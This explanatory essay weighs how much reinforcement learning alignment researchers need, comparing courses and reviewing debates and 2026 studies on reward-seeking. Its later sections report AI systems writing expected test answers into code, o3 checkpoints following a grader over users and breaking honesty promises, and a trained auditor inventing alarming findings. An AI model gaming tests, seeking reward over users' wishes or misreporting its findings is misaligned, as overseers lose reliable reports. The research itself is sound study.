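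In *ARENA learning experience*, one person studying alone logged 16 hours on the RL chapter: 2.5 on an introduction, 7 on deep Q-learning, 4 on PPO and 2.5 on RLHF. That was more than a third of the 42.7 hours the learner spent on ARENA, and twice as long as transformers and interpretability took. The learner skipped some exercises in those other chapters, so RL's share is probably a bit high.

For the 2023 program, a teaching assistant prepared talks on the same basics as the Berkeley courses, including Markov decision processes, Q-learning and policy gradients. The slides are public as *Reinforcement Learning* (2023), with a warning not to trust the part on PPO, which the teaching assistant never used.

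Hilton's curriculum focuses on topics that matter for aligning large language models, and it is harder. Hilton expects most newcomers to find it challenging, especially without a mentor. Topic 6 covers RL, and its exercise is to implement PPO and use it to train an agent on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels so that the agent can't just memorize them. The same learner reports in *DLC T6 RL* that the work took about 40 hours, including 15 preparing with ARENA's RL exercises.

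Much of the effort was debugging. The learner tested the code on tiny purpose-built environments, then on CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), then on Atari, and finally on Procgen. During training, the learner tracked how many probability ratios PPO clipped, how far the policy had moved, and how well the critic predicted returns. The critic's error swung wildly on CartPole, which the learner eventually attributed to the task being so simple that it hardly needed value estimates. The learner also used two blog posts, one on debugging RL and one on 37 implementation details of PPO. Lectures can explain the clipping formula in a few minutes but are less useful for working out why a program that seems correct isn't learning.

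### How the alternatives compare

| | Length | Exercises | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS 285 | About 80 hours with homework | Five assignments | Not among the fall 2020 topics |
| Abbeel's six videos | 3 h 27 min | None | None |
| Spinning Up | About 40 minutes for the first two parts of the introduction, and much longer to reimplement the algorithms | Two problem sets and some challenges | None in the headings of its paper list |
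| ARENA's RL chapter | 16 hours for one learner | Deep Q-learning, PPO and RLHF | RLHF |
| Hilton's RL topic | 25 hours for one learner, plus 15 of preparation | Implementing PPO | In the rest of the curriculum |
| DeepMind's lectures | About an hour and a half for the first one | The guides list only the videos | Recorded in 2021, before ChatGPT |

The hours for ARENA and Hilton's curriculum come from one learner, so they are only a rough guide. Still, the difference from CS 285 is large. ARENA reaches RLHF in about a fifth of the time CS 285 takes, but the learner logged no exercises on imitation learning, model-based RL or offline RL.

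Spinning Up's main advantage for someone working alone is automatic feedback. In the first problem set, learners write pieces of an algorithm, such as the policy for PPO, and can compare their work with published solutions. For at least some exercises, OpenAI also provides a program that runs the learner's code on random inputs and checks the outputs against those of a correct version. OpenAI says the second set covers how algorithms fail.

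Spinning Up is dated in much the same way as the Berkeley lectures, though. OpenAI's *Welcome to Spinning Up in Deep RL!* groups the key papers under thirteen headings, including safety and imitation learning, but no heading is about language models. A newer option for that topic is Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning Motivation & Math*, the third lecture in a course on RLHF. It covers training a reward model and using RL after instruction tuning, the step where a model learns from example answers.

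Rogers-Smith, Mukobi, the Spring 2025 curriculum and 80,000 Hours' 2025 list all leave out Abbeel's series and CS294-158, though other guides may include them. The omission of CS294-158 is easy to explain, since it isn't an RL course. The omission of Abbeel's series is more surprising. At three and a half hours, it's much shorter than CS 285 and covers PPO in more depth than a blog post can, which would suit readers who have been told that RL is optional. Without it, the four lists offer only brief introductions and much longer courses.

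## How much reinforcement learning alignment work needs

Reading lists include less RL than they once did. Whether that matters depends on what goes wrong when alignment researchers don't know RL, which people argued about in 2020 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

### The 2020 dispute over a bandit result

The argument was about a 2018 DeepMind result. Researchers had used RL to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on a series of *bandit* problems. In a bandit problem, the player chooses between slot machines ("arms") without knowing how often each one pays. In this series, the best arm changed from episode to episode. The trained network tried the arms and then stuck with the best one. In a related task, it kept improving after the researchers froze its weights.

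Adam Scholl wrote a post describing this as a learning algorithm that had emerged spontaneously. Some readers took it as evidence for *mesa-optimization*, the worry that training could produce a network that runs its own optimization process, perhaps with a different goal. The post's score was among the forum's highest up to then.

Rohin Shah, who had learned most of his RL as a PhD student at Berkeley, objected that the result followed from basic theory:

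1. The best policy in this task has to use past rewards, because nothing else shows which arm is good.
2. RL tends to find policies that are close to the best one.
3. So the result should surprise nobody.
4. So it shouldn't change anyone's mind about mesa-optimization.

Suppose one arm of a two-armed bandit pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a coin flip decides which arm is better. A policy that ignores its history earns 0.5 per pull on average. One that stays after a win and switches after a loss earns an average of 0.82 on the second pull, so training favors it. Using history to choose an arm is the same idea as treating a robot's whole history of camera images as its state, which the Berkeley course teaches as one of the basics.

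Shah also pointed out that good play can't show whether a network is searching through options internally or has just learned good habits.

Vaniver, another commenter, replied that many machine-learning experts have hardly touched RL, so there was no reason to expect forum readers to know its theory. Scholl replied that nearly all the DeepMind authors had published machine-learning papers before, yet they still presented the result as new. Scholl added that researchers at OpenAI, who clearly knew RL, had described a similar result in much the same way. Shah said he objected only to treating the result as strong evidence, not to the description. But he couldn't explain the DeepMind team's surprise, and he accepted that it counted against his claim that RL researchers would find the result obvious.

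Shah thought there was a 98% chance that most upvoters had missed the point. That seems too confident, because people upvote for other reasons. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced mesa-optimization, had agreed that the result wasn't new evidence but upvoted the post to encourage people to engage with academic research.

Knowing when Shah's second step fails takes more knowledge of RL than avoiding the mistake he described, which takes only a little. As he acknowledged, deep RL is not guaranteed to find the best policy. It often needs heavy tuning, and researchers tend to publish the runs that worked. If rewards are very rare, the policy may learn almost nothing.

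He also thought this background was necessary only for people who want to persuade RL researchers that their work is risky, learn from their papers, or forecast the field. Others can rely on someone who has it, and people building basic theory may not need it at all.

When another commenter asked how to learn RL, Shah declined to endorse any resource because he worried that someone would study it for two months on his recommendation and still not understand the papers. Alex Turner, who had read several textbooks, found them boring, old or superficial. He thought OpenAI's Spinning Up was a better starting point than any of them, though not better than taking a class. CS 285 is about as close to a class as free material gets, so his ranking doesn't imply that Spinning Up is better.

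### Whether reward is what a trained system aims at

Turner later started a second dispute, which takes more RL to follow. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that deep RL agents won't come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He also argues that reward is a poor match for a utility function, which ranks outcomes. In his view, reward's role is to change the network.

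His argument fits REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method from 1992. The return multiplies the gradient of the action's log-probability, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and the network doesn't need to represent reward. A robot rewarded for picking up trash may just end up with strong trash-collecting habits.

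Critics replied that other RL methods use reward differently. Turner was partly answering Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and Bostrom had written about systems that gradually build an evaluation function.

| Method | What reward does in training | How the system chooses an action |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Scales each update | Samples from its action probabilities |
| Q-learning | Sets the targets for the value estimates | Picks the action with the highest predicted return |
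| Planning with an explicit reward | May play no part | Searches for the plan with the highest reward |

Turner's claim is weakest for systems that plan. Even its defenders accept that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from searching for high reward. They don't apply this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, presumably because its search relies heavily on what its network has learned.

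The two sides also disagreed about which methods matter. PPO is a modified version of REINFORCE, and researchers at the AI company Cohere found that REINFORCE did better than PPO at RLHF. One critic answered that RLHF doesn't build new capabilities, and pointed to DreamerV3, a strong model-based system. But companies now use policy gradient methods with verifiable rewards to make models better at mathematics and code, so the algorithm Turner chose has turned out to be more relevant than the critic suggested.

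But the formula doesn't determine whether a network learns to represent reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* therefore narrows the claim, saying that running a policy from current RL methods "does not necessarily" give a system that acts to maximize reward. Researchers have to measure how often it does.

### The case for learning less RL

Much alignment research now studies language models, and the RL that companies apply to them uses only a small part of a course like CS 285. The GRPO algorithm, for example, has no critic, and the environment only appends tokens to the text. A reader who understands the policy gradient, baselines and clipping can follow most of this RL. Q-learning, planning and continuous control rarely come up.

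Learners who study those topics have less time for designing experiments, handling data and debugging code, which nearly every empirical project needs. They also can't know which parts of RL a future project will use, and they will forget much of what they don't practice. If a project needs Q-learning, they can study it then, with a concrete problem to apply it to. A team can often manage with one member who knows RL well.

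*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) gives this case some support. It describes vigji's attempt to replicate a prominent paper on RL and alignment while still a participant in ARENA. ARENA's RL chapter took one learner 16 hours.

Still, many of the behaviors that alignment researchers study now come from RL. AI systems routinely write the expected test answers into their code, train on test data or play down problems to score well, according to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. How much RL a researcher must know to study such behavior depends on the kind of work.

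### Evaluation

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

Two copies of a model were each fine-tuned on a different set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded one Python style and users preferred another. The other set swapped the two styles. If each copy writes in the style that the grader rewards in its own documents, the model is following the grader over the users.

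The reversal matters because an earlier version, whose documents named only one authority, gave misleading results. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law and switched to that style.

The team then applied the method to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, the results changed much less.

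Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task:

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards completion | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. The main effect was therefore that documents linking honesty to reward made it far more honest.

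The team also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the ordinary model and 86 for a version trained to cheat on tests.

RL made a model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about reward, which is evidence against a strong reading of Turner's claim. It doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues reward only to protect some other goal.

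vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. The effect didn't appear. One course project is weak evidence, and Olmo may simply have had less RL or different tasks. But it does suggest that the effect isn't automatic.

A reader needs little RL mathematics for this paper. The document training used ordinary next-word prediction, and the main RL fact to understand is that a policy gradient update depends only on the actions and their rewards. If an honest model and a grader-pleasing one write the same answers, they get the same rewards, so training does not favor the honest one. Explaining why o3 and Olmo differ would require knowing more about how each was trained.

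The word "episode" also needs careful reading. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode, and warns that AIs with slightly different motives pose different risks.

### Training

Researchers who run RL themselves need to know the most about it. For example, in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviors that the researchers had planted in those models' instructions.

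The first two rewards used to train the auditor failed. One scored how concerning the findings were, and the auditor learned to invent alarming ones. The other was a pass or fail for each investigation of a model with a planted behavior, and it produced an auditor that announced conclusions it hadn't established.

The version that worked had a judge compare two investigations of the same model. Half of each training batch used models with nothing planted, because without them the auditor raised too many false alarms. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku's score for avoiding false alarms was 99.6. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus's 13.1, although the reward didn't target realism.

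Someone doing this work has to notice when the auditor gets worse even though its reward is rising, and then change the reward. That requires a good understanding of reward design, advantages and how the policy's behavior changes during training. Comparing two investigations is also similar to the preference comparisons in RLHF.

RL can also be the intervention that a study tests. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used it to train traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations, including health and science. The trained models scored higher on over 80% of more than 50 benchmarks than a baseline that used the same amount of computing power. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training. To judge such a result, a reader needs to know that the baseline matters because extra training alone could have changed the scores.

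### Theory

Theoretical work varies much more in how much RL it needs. Shah's exemption for basic theory makes sense for work unrelated to how today's systems learn, but it doesn't cover the newer theory of RL itself.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, asked why RL can strengthen a trait that nobody rewarded. They derived an equation that biologists already use for natural selection, the Price equation. For a trait that an observer can read directly from a response, it reduces to

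change in average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s measures the trait in a response, and ω is that response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. PPO clips the same kind of ratio, but ω is for a whole response. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are flattering, and an update makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.08, so the share rises to 48%. The rise is the same whether flattery caused the high rewards or just tended to occur alongside something that did.

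They tested this by using GRPO to train a small language model (half a billion parameters) on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the tests. A random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so copying a hint that is right half the time earns more reward. The equation closely matched the change over 100 updates.

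*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking should spread. Under a policy gradient, a strategy grows faster if it scores well and the model already uses it often. In the earlier two-action example, the average update to the first parameter was 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If the policy chose the better action only 1% of the time, the update would be 0.01 × 0.99 × 1, or about 0.01. A rare strategy therefore grows slowly at first, but it can catch up if it helps in many environments and practice in one carries over to the rest. The hypothesis is that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely.

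The result depends on assumptions that the post's author calls unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model do the task while thinking about reward. One commenter wanted the analysis to include how hard each skill is to learn. The author replied to another that a reward-seeker can still behave exactly as its developers intended, so predicting reward-seeking isn't the same as predicting harm.

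Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal account of which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers use measurements to compare and test arguments that are still mostly qualitative. The team checked it on several RL setups and models. Readers of the paper need to be comfortable with policies, expected rewards and how updates change probabilities.

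Some alignment theory uses older kinds of RL. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) studies an agent that looks for cheese on a grid. The cheese is in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. During training, the agent first moves up and left at random, then heads reliably for the top-left area, and finally goes straight to the cheese. At each stage its *regret*, the amount by which its return falls short of the best possible, goes down while a measure of the policy's complexity goes up. This is much closer to what CS 285 teaches than most work on chatbots is.

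### Interpretability

Someone studying how RL changes a model needs to know at least enough RL to understand what the training could have strengthened, though someone studying how a finished model stores facts may not need any.

Højmark and colleagues report two examples from Anthropic. A monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of a sample of RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found different internal patterns for environments that were easier and harder to cheat in. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward during training. This intervention provides better evidence than a correlation would, but understanding the result requires knowing what the reward measured.

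RL can also change what an interpretability researcher is measuring. If a researcher finds an internal direction that represents flattery, the next update may rotate it. The second term of the full Price equation accounts for such changes. Soubki and colleagues avoided the problem by training only the layers above the one they measured. Researchers who can't do this may have to find the direction again at each checkpoint.

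### Evidence on learners' outcomes

The best evidence on whether studying RL helps would come from comparing the research produced or jobs obtained by similar people who did and didn't study it. The cases described here are much weaker evidence.

Ziegler's six-week route to OpenAI is a single case. He was a podcast guest partly because his plan had worked, and people whose similar plans failed are less likely to tell their stories. vigji's project, whose code and results are public, shows that someone can attempt serious research on RL during a short program, but not how much the RL teaching contributed or what the participant already knew. Shah and Turner both learned a lot of RL in graduate school, partly through conversations and their own research, so their careers are weak evidence about learning from videos alone.
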